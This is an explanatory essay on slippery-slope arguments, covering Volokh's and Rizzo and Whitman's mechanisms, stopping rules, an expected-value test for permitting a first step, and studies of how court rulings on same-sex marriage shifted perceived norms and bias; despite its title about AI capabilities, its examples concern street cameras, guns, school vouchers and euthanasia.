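# Does permitting one AI capability make riskier ones acceptable later?

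## What a slippery-slope argument claims, and when it is a fallacy

A slippery-slope argument opposes one decision on the ground that it would make another, worse decision more likely. Such arguments are common in debates over euthanasia, gun control, free speech and surveillance. For example, a city council might consider putting video cameras on its shopping streets, only to record footage that officers would look at after a crime. Some residents who accept that use might still oppose the plan because they expect the police to add live facial recognition later, using software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they are filmed. *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Leong, 2021) lists the slippery-slope debate among the technology's leading ethical issues. In 2001, when Nebraska was considering cameras to catch traffic offenders, a representative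 of the American Civil Liberties Union asked whether buses, city parks and restrooms would come next.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh quotes that remark in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He calls the first step A and the later step B, and uses "slippery slope" for any case where A, which a person may well like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about B, which that person opposes. In the council's case, A is the recording cameras and B is live facial recognition. Permission for A can be a law, a regulator's approval, or a company's decision to ship a feature. Normalization is a change in what people regard as ordinary or acceptable, caused by exposure to a practice or simply by someone in authority allowing it. It is probably the route from A to B that most people have in mind, but Volokh lists others that need no change of values. For instance, face recognition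 costs less to add once the cameras are up.

### The logical and the empirical version

*Slippery Slope Arguments* (Jefferson, 2014), a survey of the philosophical literature, separates a logical version of the argument from an empirical one. The logical version concerns what else a person is committed to by accepting one practice. For example, someone might argue that whoever accepts police cameras has no principled ground for refusing face-recognition software, because an officer on the corner may already look out for wanted faces, an officer watching a screen does the same thing, and the software only does it faster. Jefferson's own example is John Keown's argument that a doctor who performs voluntary euthanasia must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing patients who cannot consent.

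If A and B are alike in everything that matters morally, this kind of reasoning supports accepting B because A is acceptable just as much as it supports rejecting A because B is wrong. Some defenders of cognitive enhancement argue that since schools already try to improve thinking through small classes and better teaching, acting on the brain directly should also be acceptable.

Another form of the logical version comes from the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Suppose the council may acceptably keep the street footage for one day. If keeping it for any given number of days is acceptable, one more day can hardly matter, and repeating that step eventually justifies keeping it for ten years. Jefferson reports wide agreement that arguments of this form fail. Two things can be different even if the boundary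 between them is blurred. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, so the choice of 30 is partly arbitrary, but that doesn't mean 90 would do as well. An arbitrary line can also stay where it is. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that setting the minimum jury size at six rather than five is arbitrary only among nearby numbers, and that once a court has chosen six, everyone knows where the line is.

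The logical version therefore adds little by itself. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, excludes it from the definition of a slippery-slope argument. If the case for A also justifies an unacceptable B, then something is wrong with that case, whether or not anyone ever does B. For Lister, every genuine slippery-slope argument is a causal claim about what people will later decide.

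This is the empirical version, and a clear line between A and B does not refute it. Volokh would have the worried resident ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, rather than whether a line exists. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that a distinction can be reasonable and still fail to hold once a policy rests on it. Lister illustrates this with two imaginary judges. The first approves A on a principle that she reads as stopping short of B. The second would have refused A and thinks her principle mistaken, but he has to follow precedent, and he reads the principle as covering B as well. When B comes before him he allows it, and the law ends up where neither judge thinks best. The logical claim that A and B are indistinguishable can therefore help bring about B even if it is false, so long as enough of the people who decide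 later believe it.

### Warnings and events

The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find three parts in every slippery-slope argument: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later one that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. They distinguish the argument, which is a prediction, from the slippery-slope event, in which the first decision did help bring about the second.

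The distinction matters because the prediction can affect the outcome. Rizzo and Whitman compare it to a recession forecast, which may lead consumers to cut their spending. If opponents persuade the council that cameras will lead to face recognition, the council may never buy the cameras, and no one will observe a slope. Or the council may buy the cameras and ban face recognition software in the same vote. Volokh gives this role to advocacy groups, whose warnings may stop the first step or build opposition to later ones.

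So a warning about B was not necessarily foolish just because B never happened. But if critics could count every such case as a success, nothing could refute their theory, so they need evidence that the warning helped prevent B. An example would be minutes of a council meeting in which councillors give fear of face recognition as their reason for a ban.

### Three objections and the replies to them

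Some critics think that the whole form of reasoning assumes something odd about people. Rizzo and Whitman collect three objections of this sort.

Rizzo and Whitman argue that allowing A now can make B more likely later, even if B is bad and later decision-makers are free to refuse it. They are answering the objection that we could allow A and refuse B when the time comes, and that predicting a failure to refuse seems to treat future decision-makers as automata. A decision made now can change what later decision-makers stand to gain or lose. For example, a government has a stronger motive to regulate how people live when taxpayers bear the cost of unhealthy habits, although nothing compels it to. Accepting one argument can also make a similar one easier to accept. Rizzo and Whitman's most important reply, in their view, is that no single group makes both decisions. If a council installs cameras,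 for instance, its members will eventually leave office, the police chief will retire, and a national government may overrule their successors.

The imputation objection, which comes from rational choice theory, is that if B follows from A with high probability, a rational person will already have counted the harm of B against A, so A should not look attractive in the first place. Rizzo and Whitman note that anyone who makes this objection has more or less accepted that the harm of B is a reason against A. People are short-sighted, and a slippery-slope warning is one way to make them consider a distant harm at all. The person who decides may also not be the one who is harmed. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic party enjoys having been kind, while everybody is harmed by the weaker rule.

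The objection from presentism is harder to answer. People who later adopt B will presumably think it right, and it is not obvious why today's values should outrank theirs. Rizzo and Whitman reply that present decisions shape the circumstances in which people make later ones. A future council might be right, in its situation, to switch on face recognition, but people today may still prefer not to create that situation. They may also want their society to end up with certain values, and restrict its later choices in advance.

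Jefferson reports an argument by the philosopher Thomas Douglas that if future generations will accept B, that is some evidence that B is acceptable. He concludes that the more likely the slide is, the less reason we have to fear it. Values do sometimes change for the better, and Jefferson gives the example of the path from the abolition of slavery to the acceptance of interracial marriage. But she thinks Douglas's argument misses the most common cases, in which the fear is that people who already hold different values will get their way. The argument also has little force when B comes about because it has become cheap, since a lower price is not evidence that B is acceptable.

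### What a sound argument has to contain

Much of the later work builds on Schauer's "Slippery Slopes" (Harvard Law Review, 1985), which calls A the "instant case" and B the "danger case". According to Mayo's summary in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (1992), someone making a genuine slope argument concedes that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself. The danger case must be objectionable in itself, distinguishable from the instant case at least in words, and more likely once the instant case is in place.

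These conditions exclude several similar arguments. A resident who thinks that recording cameras already invade privacy is objecting to A itself, whatever it leads to. A resident who complains that an ordinance allows "any technology that helps to catch criminals" is objecting to its breadth, since it would cover face recognition from the first day. Schauer's example of excess breadth was a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb because they might endanger the public, a reason that would immediately apply to much of the speech that the American constitution protects. He also excluded objections to the authority of whoever decides, such as the objection that a court that approves six-person juries is claiming the power to set the size of juries. Mayo doubts this last exclusion because people mostly resist such a power out of fear of how it will be used next, and he seems right. For example,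 a police force that put up cameras without asking the council would have partly settled who decides about face recognition software.

Schauer called many slippery-slope arguments exaggerated and put the burden of empirical support on whoever makes them, in a passage that the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) sets out what that support would have to cover. In Walton's scheme, someone is considering a first action that would lead through a sequence of others to a catastrophe. The person can stop at the start, but the sequence passes through a "gray zone" with no clear edges, and at some unpredictable point inside it the person loses control. "Drivers", such as precedent or public acceptance, push the sequence along.

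Walton's example of a reasonable slippery-slope argument is a father's advice to his daughter, a student who has been offered heroin at a party. The first doses bring pleasure, which leads her to take more. People differ in how fast they become addicted, so she cannot know in advance when she will no longer be able to stop, and after that point withdrawal keeps her using. Each step has a known mechanism. Slippery-slope arguments in public controversies seldom meet this standard, because people state only the first and last steps. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. The Economist answered that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton calls the exchange a stalemate, and the side giving the warning has to break it by filling in the missing steps.

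Walton's definition is too strict for most policy questions. A legislature rarely loses control the way an addict does, because it can repeal what it passed, and a slope that makes B twice as likely is worth knowing about even if B remains easy to refuse. Volokh's looser definition fits such cases better, and Walton's premises are more useful as a list of gaps to look for. Jefferson also checks whether the speaker secretly objects to A, in which case honesty requires saying so. She then checks whether anyone in the society is already pushing for B, as when groups that support a ban on trans fats also lobby against other unhealthy foods. The prediction is about a particular society, so the absence of a slide elsewhere refutes it only if the two places are alike in the relevant ways.

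Someone making a slippery-slope argument commits a fallacy when they treat a blurred boundary as no boundary, present a possible outcome as certain, or fail to explain how A would lead anyone to B. A slippery-slope argument need not have any of these faults. The philosopher David Enoch has proposed rejecting all such arguments because people are bad at telling the sound ones from the unsound, though his own reasoning is something of a slippery-slope argument. Fumagalli (2018), in *Slipping on Slippery Slope Arguments*, maintains that such blanket rejections do not withstand scrutiny. Lister takes a middle position. He fears that slope arguments mix separate disputes together, so that people who agree about A end up fighting over it because of B. He would accept them only under fairly stringent conditions, including good reason to think that nobody can remove the tendency for A to lead to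 B.

### Weighing A against the added risk of B

Even a sound argument may not be a sufficient one. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, reconstructs the usual reasoning as a move from "A will probably lead to something immoral" to "A is probably immoral", and that move leaves out whatever good A does. Volokh has the person deciding ask how much they like A, how much they dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. Those questions translate into a simple rule. Let v be the value of A taken alone and h the harm of B. Let p1 be the probability of B if A goes ahead, and p0 the probability of B if it does not. Allowing A is worth v − p1 × h on average, and refusing it is worth −p0 × h. It therefore makes sense to oppose A when

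v < (p1 − p0) × h.

For example, suppose the cameras would bring the city 10 units of benefit, live facial recognition would do 100 units of harm, and the chance that the city adopts facial recognition without the cameras is 0.30. If the cameras raise that chance to 0.35, they add 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of expected harm, which is less than their benefit, so the council should allow them. If they raise it to 0.45, they add 15 units, and the council should refuse. The added harm equals the benefit when the chance rises to 0.40.

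A campaigner who multiplied the whole of p1 by the harm would get 35 units in the milder case and oppose the cameras there too. This is a tempting mistake, but it attributes to A a risk that was there already. Volokh notes that refusing A may also provoke a backlash that helps to bring about B. In that case p0 is larger than p1, and the slope is a reason in favour of A.

The council may have a third choice, allowing the cameras together with a stopping rule (a law, contract or technical limit meant to keep A from leading to B). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that enforcing a ban on face recognition takes 2 units off the cameras' value, leaving 8, and lowers p1 from 0.45 to 0.36. The cameras then add 6 units of expected harm, so the plan now passes, though it failed without the ban. Stopping rules are a way to avoid what Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency", the loss of a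 good A through fear of B. Rizzo and Whitman warn that stopping rules can slip too, because once people question the rule itself, they can move it in small steps, much as they would have moved the decisions it was meant to control.

Nobody has real values for these quantities, and p1 and p0 are especially hard to estimate. For p1, The Volokh Conspiracy (2022), the blog on which Volokh serialized his article, suggests asking what share of the people who now oppose B would change sides after A. Even a small share is enough if those people decide the outcome. p0 is hard to estimate because A and B often have a common cause, such as cheaper technology, competition or a change of government. After a wave of robberies, a city may buy cameras one year and face recognition the next, but perhaps it would have bought face recognition without the cameras. The Incidental Economist goes further and argues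 that where B follows A, shared motives explain both, and A does not lead to B.

That goes too far, because even when A and B share a motive, A can still make B more likely. Lister gives the example of a line of American decisions on sexual privacy. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on the use of contraceptives by married couples, and three concurring justices denied that the ruling had wider implications. The court relied on it in 1972 to extend the right to unmarried couples, and later cited it as the starting point for striking down laws against homosexual sodomy. Attitudes to sex were changing throughout, so the later rulings might have come anyway. But the judges did use the earlier decision, and Lister concludes only that without it the last of these rulings might have come later. The example also shows why p1 and p0 need a time limit, since A has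 an effect even if it only makes B happen sooner.

Volokh left detailed case histories out of his article because it is hard to tell whether B would have happened without A. Such histories can still be useful if they cover the same four questions. What did a government or company allow, and what followed? Would B have happened anyway, judging by places that never permitted A and by pressures already at work? Which mechanism does the record support, for instance through a judgment that cites the earlier permission or a budget that shows the earlier equipment being reused? What slowed or stopped the slide?

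## How one permission can lead to another

A city can move from cameras that record to face recognition even if no resident changes their mind about either. Volokh opens his list of mechanisms with an imaginary vote in which this happens.

### The camera vote

Here A is putting video cameras on street lamps, with the police recording over the tapes every day. B is adding face-recognition software and keeping the recordings permanently. Volokh supposes that, if cameras were free, 20% of the public would want none, 20% would want only A, and 60% would want B but would take A if they could not get B. He then supposes that 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. That leaves 14% of the public (70% of 20%) who would pay for A but oppose B, and 42% (70% of 60%) who would pay for either. Volokh invented these figures and calls the mix "highly stylized".

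| Voters | Share | A, starting from no cameras | B, starting from no cameras | B, once the cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | no | no | no |
| Want A only, accept the cost | 14% | yes | no | no |
| Want A only, object to the cost | 6% | no | no | no |
| Want B, accept the cost | 42% | yes | yes | yes |
| Want B, object to the cost | 18% | no | no | yes |
| **In favour** | | **56%** | **42%** | **60%** |

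Volokh assumes that a change needs about 55% support to get through both houses of a legislature and past the executive. At the outset, A passes with 56%, but B would fail with 42%. A few years later, after the city has bought the cameras, wired them and protected them from vandals, someone proposes B at no extra cost. The 18% who always liked B but objected to the cost no longer have a reason to vote against it, so B passes with 60%. They also won't vote to take the cameras down, because that would not bring the money back.

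Nobody's values have changed. The 14% who voted for A but oppose B have the most to regret, because without them A would have failed too. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope.

The result depends on what share of people object to the cost. If Volokh's other figures stay the same, the slide happens only when that share is between about 8% and 31%. Below 8%, B would pass at the start, so the city would have got face recognition without adopting A first. Above 31%, A doesn't pass either.

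A first step can make later ones easier in ways other than saving money. Volokh suggests asking what equipment, information, experience and legal power it will give the government, and what else each of these would make easier. His example of information is gun registration, which tells a government who owns guns. It can hardly confiscate them without knowing that. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped to cause it. Experience matters because many voters oppose a large reform for fear that officials will botch it. If a small voucher scheme for private schools works after some years of difficulty, it may win those voters over to a large one.

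In a legal-cost slope, A removes a legal obstacle to B. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the police from searching every house in a town for guns. But if owners have registered their guns and the legislature later bans them, a magistrate may accept a register entry as enough reason to search that owner's home. Volokh thinks that for guns, only this slope and the ordinary cost-lowering one are fairly plausible.

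### When a compromise is stable

In the camera vote, A can lead to B because some voters like A, the middle option, least. They would rather spend nothing, but if the city is going to spend the money, they want as much surveillance as it will buy. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked because a graph of these voters' approval, with no cameras, A and B in order along the bottom, is high at both ends and low in the middle.

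A compromise can hold when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose that 30% want no cameras, 40% want A and 30% want B, and that everyone at either extreme prefers A to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join the supporters of B to bring in A, and then join the opponents of all cameras to keep B out. Volokh says slippery slopes are unlikely when voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and hold fixed, single-peaked preferences. Under those conditions, if B is unpopular today, it will be just as unpopular after A is adopted. He grants that these assumptions are often a sensible first approximation, but each of his mechanisms requires at least one of them to be false.

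### Enforcement, equality and administration

Voters may also dislike the middle because people evade the rule that A creates, which can lead to an enforcement-need slope. Some voters never much wanted the rule, but they like seeing others flout it even less, so they support stricter measures. Volokh overlooked a slope of this kind when he wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers running red lights. The authorities would post the ticket to the car's owner, who could escape it by showing that someone else was driving. Readers pointed out that drivers might wear floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that this would create pressure to make owners pay no matter who was driving. Volokh did not mind that outcome, but someone who did could have asked for the same law to ban owner liability. Later legislators could repeal the ban, but they might hesitate to.

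In an equality slope, the middle option looks unfair. Volokh imagines a state that gives parents no vouchers for private schools. Policy A would give them vouchers for secular private schools, and policy B would add religious ones. Some voters want no vouchers but think excluding religious schools is worse than funding all private schools. Others want vouchers for all private schools but would prefer none to a program that excludes religious ones.

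| Order of preference | Share | Nothing to A | A to B | Nothing to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, secular only, all | 10% | no | no | no |
| None, all, secular only | 20% | no | yes | no |
| Secular only, none, all | 20% | yes | no | no |
| Secular only, all, none | 10% | yes | no | yes |
| All, none, secular only | 10% | no | yes | yes |
| All, secular only, none | 30% | yes | yes | yes |
| **In favour** | | **60%** | **60%** | **50%** |

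With a bar of 55%, the state cannot go straight to vouchers for all schools, but it can get there in two votes. It cannot then go back, because only 50% would support that. Most of these voters see a real difference between secular and religious schools, but this does not prevent the outcome. The swing group can also be much smaller than it is here. In another of Volokh's breakdowns, 54% want vouchers for all schools, and 2% with multi-peaked preferences are enough to pass them.

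Volokh thinks an equality slope seems to have operated in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then stopped requiring that the illness be terminal, and later accepted mental suffering. In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court considered the case of a physically healthy woman of fifty whose two sons had died. It held that the test was whether the suffering was irreversible, whatever its source. The court found the doctor guilty only of neglecting procedural safeguards and imposed no punishment.

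Judges can also require equal treatment when the legislature is content with the compromise. If lawmakers ban picketing outside people's homes but exempt labour disputes, an American court will probably strike down the whole ban because it favours one kind of speech. The legislators' preferences may be single-peaked, but the judges' are not, because they would accept a complete ban or no ban but not the compromise.

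An administration-cost slope occurs when a compromise takes too much work to apply, or forces officials to make too many judgements that look arbitrary. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let the police search murder scenes without a warrant, partly because it saw no way to limit the exception to murder. Rape, robbery and burglary are also serious crimes, and courts are reluctant to tell a legislature that one crime is less serious than another.

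### What people infer from a permission

The attitude-altering slope is the one that involves normalization. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dials. In 2001, Congress was considering whether to let the government track the addresses people emailed and the web pages they visited, also without a warrant. According to Volokh, both sides argued about how closely this resembled recording telephone numbers, and few people asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. They assumed the older practice was proper because it was legal.

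This can be a mistake, but Volokh thinks it is often a reasonable shortcut. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reason that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, and conclude that it is dangerous. People might likewise treat a permission as evidence that someone has checked. Volokh therefore expects attitude-altering slopes where many people, or at least a swing group, have no strong views, where they trust the institution that decided, and where the subject seems to need expertise. He also expects pragmatists to be more susceptible than people who reason from an ideology. He calls these conjectures "unproven, but I think plausible".

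Which later permissions become more acceptable depends on why people think the first was granted. One person may conclude from red-light cameras that the police may photograph drivers who are breaking the law. Another may conclude that the government may record anything that happens in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. Writing down the reason is only a partial safeguard. In 1979 the court reasoned partly that telephone customers knew the company kept records, because their bills listed their long-distance calls. That argument did not fit the internet, and by 2001 it was no longer part of the debate.

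An attitude-altering slope can also be good. People who oppose a market in human organs might see a small one work well and change their minds for good reasons. Volokh advises people who oppose a later step to risk the first step only if they have some doubt about their own view of the later one and are fairly confident that any experience that persuades others would persuade them too.

A first step may make B look moderate even if people draw no conclusion from it. Before a city has banned any handguns, a total handgun ban is the extreme proposal. Once it has banned small, cheap ones, some campaigners will be calling for a ban on all firearms, and the total handgun ban is now in the middle. Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1992 that an option is more appealing when it lies between two others and less appealing when it is at the end of the range. They called this extremeness aversion. In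 one experiment that Volokh describes, people chose between two cameras, and 50% picked the mid-level model over the cheap one. Other participants could also choose a more expensive model, and among those who picked one of the original two, about 72% chose the mid-level camera. Researchers later found the same effect in mock juries deciding legal cases.

The camera result may well not apply to politics. The participants gained an option, whereas a city that adopts A also loses one, because doing nothing is no longer under debate. The participants also had no settled opinion of the cameras, while many people have one about guns or surveillance.

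In an erroneous-evaluation slope, people misjudge the effects of A. For example, crime may fall for unrelated reasons after a new law passes, and voters who credit the law then want more laws like it. The risk is greatest when the benefits are easier to count than the costs, or when the people who measure the results also campaigned for the policy. Volokh mentions the Brady Act, a federal law that requires background checks on gun buyers. Its supporters pointed to falling gun crime and more than 500,000 blocked purchases, but two leading criminologists who favoured gun control found no measurable effect on homicide or suicide rates. People who fear B can try to get a sound evaluation method written into the law while A is still under debate and they have some bargaining power.

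### Steps too small to fight

Small-change tolerance is people's willingness to accept changes that seem too minor to oppose. It requires neither a change of attitude nor an unpopular middle position. People have limited time for politics and spend it on large proposals. If a legislator wants to ban .50-calibre rifles, which are rare, most voters will not care much. They may go along with politicians or newspapers they usually trust, and those who object risk looking like extremists over something trivial. Reporters also lose interest, since the sixth step in a series is hardly news. A series of bans may therefore pass one at a time even if voters would have rejected them as a package.

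According to Volokh, small steps tend to succeed when respected institutions back them, or when a committed minority wants them and the majority is only mildly opposed. These conditions are more useful than the story libertarians tell about a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Volokh says he has not checked the story and that real frogs may not behave this way.

Small steps can also be harder to take than one large one. People who hate every tax increase will fight each of ten rises of two percentage points, so a government might do better to go from 20% to 40% at once. And journalists report even minor changes on a subject such as abortion.

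### Power and momentum

A first step can also change who has influence over the next one. Volokh calls this a political-power slope. Suppose half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half do not and favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against it. The legislature instead requires buyers to take a slow and expensive safety course, which existing owners accept because it doesn't affect them. Over the years some owners die or move away, fewer newcomers buy guns, and owners fall to 40% of voters. Opposition to the ban is now 47% (40% × 80% + 60% × 25%), so the ban can pass.

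These numbers are also invented, and they rest on the assumption that residents whom the course deters from owning a gun think like typical non-owners. If those residents still hold the views of gun owners, opposition stays at 52.5%. Legalizing marijuana sales while banning advertising is an example that depends less on such an assumption. Legal sales would create a large industry with money, employees and a strong motive to lobby against the ban.

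A political-momentum slope depends on how strong a movement appears to be. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill in 1991, supporters of gun control celebrated the defeat of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, as much as the bill itself. Legislators do not know exactly how many votes they will lose by opposing a lobby, so they learn about its strength when it is defeated. They may then support a further measure they were afraid to support before, even though their opinion of it has not changed. Donors and activists also prefer causes that can win. This kind of slope requires that people are uncertain about the movement's strength and that the movement has further aims.

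This partly justifies judging a proposal by who is making it, which usually counts as bad reasoning. A voter seldom has time to work out whether registration will lead to confiscation. But if the groups behind registration have said they want confiscation, the voter has an easy way to predict what they will ask for next. Volokh thinks such a voter may reasonably start from a presumption against A, and drop it if A turns out to be very good or very unlikely to lead further. He adds that judging proposals this way may make politics nastier.

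### The slippery slope inefficiency

Suppose that, in the camera vote, the 14% who want A but not B expect A to lead to B and so vote no. Support for A falls to 42%, and the city gets no cameras, although 56% of the public thought that A on its own was worth the money. This loss is the slippery slope inefficiency, and it can occur even if the 14% are right to fear B, because they cannot get the outcome they would like best, A with no danger of B.

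One way to prevent the next step would be to buy cameras that do not work with face-recognition software, so that adding it later would still cost money. A constitutional right can also prevent a further step. Before the Supreme Court recognized an individual right to own guns in 2008, Volokh suggested that such a right could make gun control easier to pass, because owners who trusted the courts to block a total ban would have less to fear from registration. But the right might also change attitudes, and after some years judges or voters might use it to undo the registration law. To counter political momentum, he suggests a bargain that gives each side something, such as a new gun control together with the repeal of an old one, so that neither side looks like the winner.

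How closely courts supervise a legislature also affects whether one permission leads to another. In *Baker v. State* (1999), Vermont's supreme court required the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage, partly because the legislature had already allowed gay couples to adopt and banned discrimination against gay people. Given those laws, the state could not plausibly claim a policy of favouring heterosexual parents. Many people had earlier dismissed the warning that hate-crime laws would help bring about gay marriage. Whatever one thinks of the result, legislators elsewhere could conclude that granting part of what a group asks for is dangerous. Volokh proposes that courts tolerate some inconsistency in legislation, which would make partial measures safer to pass.

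### Rizzo and Whitman's four processes

Rizzo and Whitman discuss some of the same ideas, but they focus mainly on how people who must give reasons, such as judges, come to accept one argument after another. Their "altered economic incentives" process resembles the cost-lowering slope, but an unintended side effect often drives it. For example, a government caps the shop price of milk, and producers make less of it. Consumers then vote to cap what producers pay for their supplies, although nobody wanted this second cap at the start.

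Their process of "separately validated propositions" is a voting puzzle like Volokh's. In their example, 49% of the public want more generous welfare, but would rather keep current policy than combine it with tighter immigration rules. Another 49% prefer current policy, but want tighter immigration rules if welfare becomes more generous. The remaining 2% want both. Generous welfare passes with 51%, and then tighter immigration rules pass with a different 51%. The country ends up with both, which 98% of the public like less than the original policy.

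The example is striking but weaker than Volokh's. Neither vote would have passed under his 55% threshold. And if 98% of the public regret the outcome, they can presumably vote to reverse it. Rizzo and Whitman reply that reversing a policy is often harder than adopting it. That is true of some policies, but the example then depends on how hard the policy is to reverse as much as on the votes.

The other two processes have no exact counterpart in Volokh's list. One, "sorites with precedent," is a version of the paradox of the heap that can happen in a court. Rizzo and Whitman place all possible cases on a scale from 1, where the judge should clearly act, to 0, where the judge clearly should not, and treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. Suppose a judge acts in a case at 0.95. The next case, at 0.90, is similar, so the court follows precedent and acts again. After seventeen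 steps of 0.05, it is acting in a case at 0.10. Small-change tolerance depends on nobody looking closely, but this process can happen even when judges examine every case with care, because they compare each case only with the last one. The direction depends on the first case, so a court that began by refusing to act in a case at 0.05 could end up refusing in cases where it clearly should act.

"Humean beneficence" is named after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that kindness towards a particular person comes naturally, while respect for general rules has to be learned. A judge may want to release a well-meaning person from a contract they signed without thinking. But judges also care about their reputation for following precedent, so at first only the most compassionate will do it. Each exception makes the next one less risky to a judge's reputation, so a slightly less compassionate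 judge will make it. In the end the courts enforce contracts less strictly than almost any of the judges would have dared to at the beginning. Most of them may think the system has become too lenient, because each judge gets the satisfaction of being kind in their own case, while everyone shares the harm from weaker rules.

Rizzo and Whitman name four things that make slopes more likely:

- The people who decide hold different theories. One judge extends a rule from case 1 to case 2 for one reason, another extends it from case 2 to case 3 for a different reason, and nobody's theory supports the whole path.
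- The theory they share uses vague terms. A rule against enforcing contracts made under "coercion" can expand as people find new things to call coercive.
- The theory is clear but hard to apply. "Choose the rule that creates the most wealth" is definite enough, but a court lacks the data to follow it and falls back on comparison with earlier cases.
- The wider tradition in which they argue puts few limits on what counts as an acceptable theory, so new ones keep arriving.

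Volokh's conditions are mostly about what voters want and how much they know. Rizzo and Whitman's are about the quality of the reasons for a decision, and they apply best to courts, regulators and other bodies that have to justify each decision by pointing to an earlier one.

### Stopping rules and how they fail

Most people would rather draw a line between A and B than weigh A against the added risk of B and accept or reject both. Rizzo and Whitman compare several ways to draw that line, and each has a weakness.

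An arbitrary line is clear. For example, a state that does not want to execute people with intellectual disabilities might forbid executing anyone with an IQ below 71. A court can apply that rule without comparing defendants, but nobody can explain why the cutoff should be 71 rather than 70, which weakens the resolve of whoever has to defend it.

A court can instead appeal to a rule's purpose. If a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians, a judge who looks only at the word "vehicle" might gradually extend the ban to motorized toys and wheelchairs, while one who keeps the purpose in mind will probably stop sooner. This works only if the purpose is clearer than the rule. For example, American courts decide whether a work is obscene partly by asking if it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and judges may disagree about value even more than about obscenity.

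The compromise is a line based on a reason, such as a rule that releases people from contracts they signed under physical threat. Such a line is easier to defend than a bare number, but it won't fit that reason perfectly. Rizzo and Whitman imagine one person who signs because someone threatens to pull out the last hair on his head, and another who signs because someone threatens to recount his abusive childhood to him in frightening detail. The rule protects the first and not the second, although the second seems to have the better case, and every such mismatch is an argument for moving the line.

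Rizzo and Whitman also list ways to make a rule harder to change, including supermajority requirements, constitutional limits and a burden of proof on whoever wants the change. These are suited to cases where one permission leads to another through argument or voting. They do less when the next step becomes cheaper, because more people then have a reason to want the rule changed.

### What would count as evidence

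None of this shows how often slippery slopes occur. Volokh's voting tables illustrate what could happen under plausible conditions, and he writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". He asks for statistical models, psychological studies and histories of particular laws, including cases in which a slide seemed likely but never happened.

Some of the missing numbers would not be hard to get. The camera vote depends on how many people like face recognition but object to paying for it, which a survey could measure. If there are few such people, the cost-lowering slope poses little threat in that city. If the attitude-altering slope is real, people will think better of B after learning that A is allowed. An experimenter can test that directly by telling only half of the participants that A is already legal and then asking everyone about B.

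## Experiments on whether accepting one step changes attitudes to the next

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, came close to running that experiment. In 2015 the US Supreme Court was about to decide *Obergefell v. Hodges*, on whether same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, they recruited more than 1,600 people and had them read an article about the case. One version said the court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, and the other said it probably would not. People who read the first version thought other Americans were more supportive. They also expressed more support for gay marriage and for gay people.

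The Supreme Court's actual ruling on gay marriage had less effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times over the five months around the ruling. Right after it, people's estimates of how much others supported gay marriage rose sharply, but their own opinions did not change during the study. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a later Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers, adds that the pattern was the same among liberals and conservatives.

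The experiment assigned articles to readers at random, so the article probably caused the difference between the two groups. But readers answered soon afterward, and some may have repeated what the article said without changing their minds. The surveys followed a real court ruling for months, but they had no comparison group because the ruling applied to the whole United States. Perceived norms jumped straight after the ruling, which is unlikely to be part of a slow trend, so the change is probably real.

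Neither study provides much evidence about a later step. In an attitude-altering slope, people go from "A is allowed" to "B is fine", and Tankard and Paluck mostly measured what people thought of A. Still, a change in perceived norms could make B more likely even if private opinions stay the same. A resident who thinks the neighbours now accept cameras may not bother to write to the council about face recognition, and a councillor may expect to lose fewer votes for supporting it. That would resemble Volokh's political-momentum slope.

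### Legalization and backlash in the American states

Five months is a short time for attitudes to change. Eric Hehman of McGill University and his colleagues studied about a million responses that volunteers gave over twelve years to online tests of anti-gay bias. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., did so before the Supreme Court ruled for the whole country. Bias was already falling before these states legalized, and it fell faster afterwards.

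In the other 15 states, bias had also been falling, but it rose after the Supreme Court required them to allow same-sex marriage. Hehman told the news site Inverse that he could not explain this backlash from his data. He suspected that people had seen the ruling as a threat to their values, and that the rise had since levelled off or even reversed.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the timescale of public policy. The states legalized in different years, so a single national trend would not easily produce a faster fall in each state after that state's own date. But the dates were not assigned at random. Campaigners may have been more able to win in states where opinion was about to change quickly, in which case a common cause produced both the law and the fall in bias.

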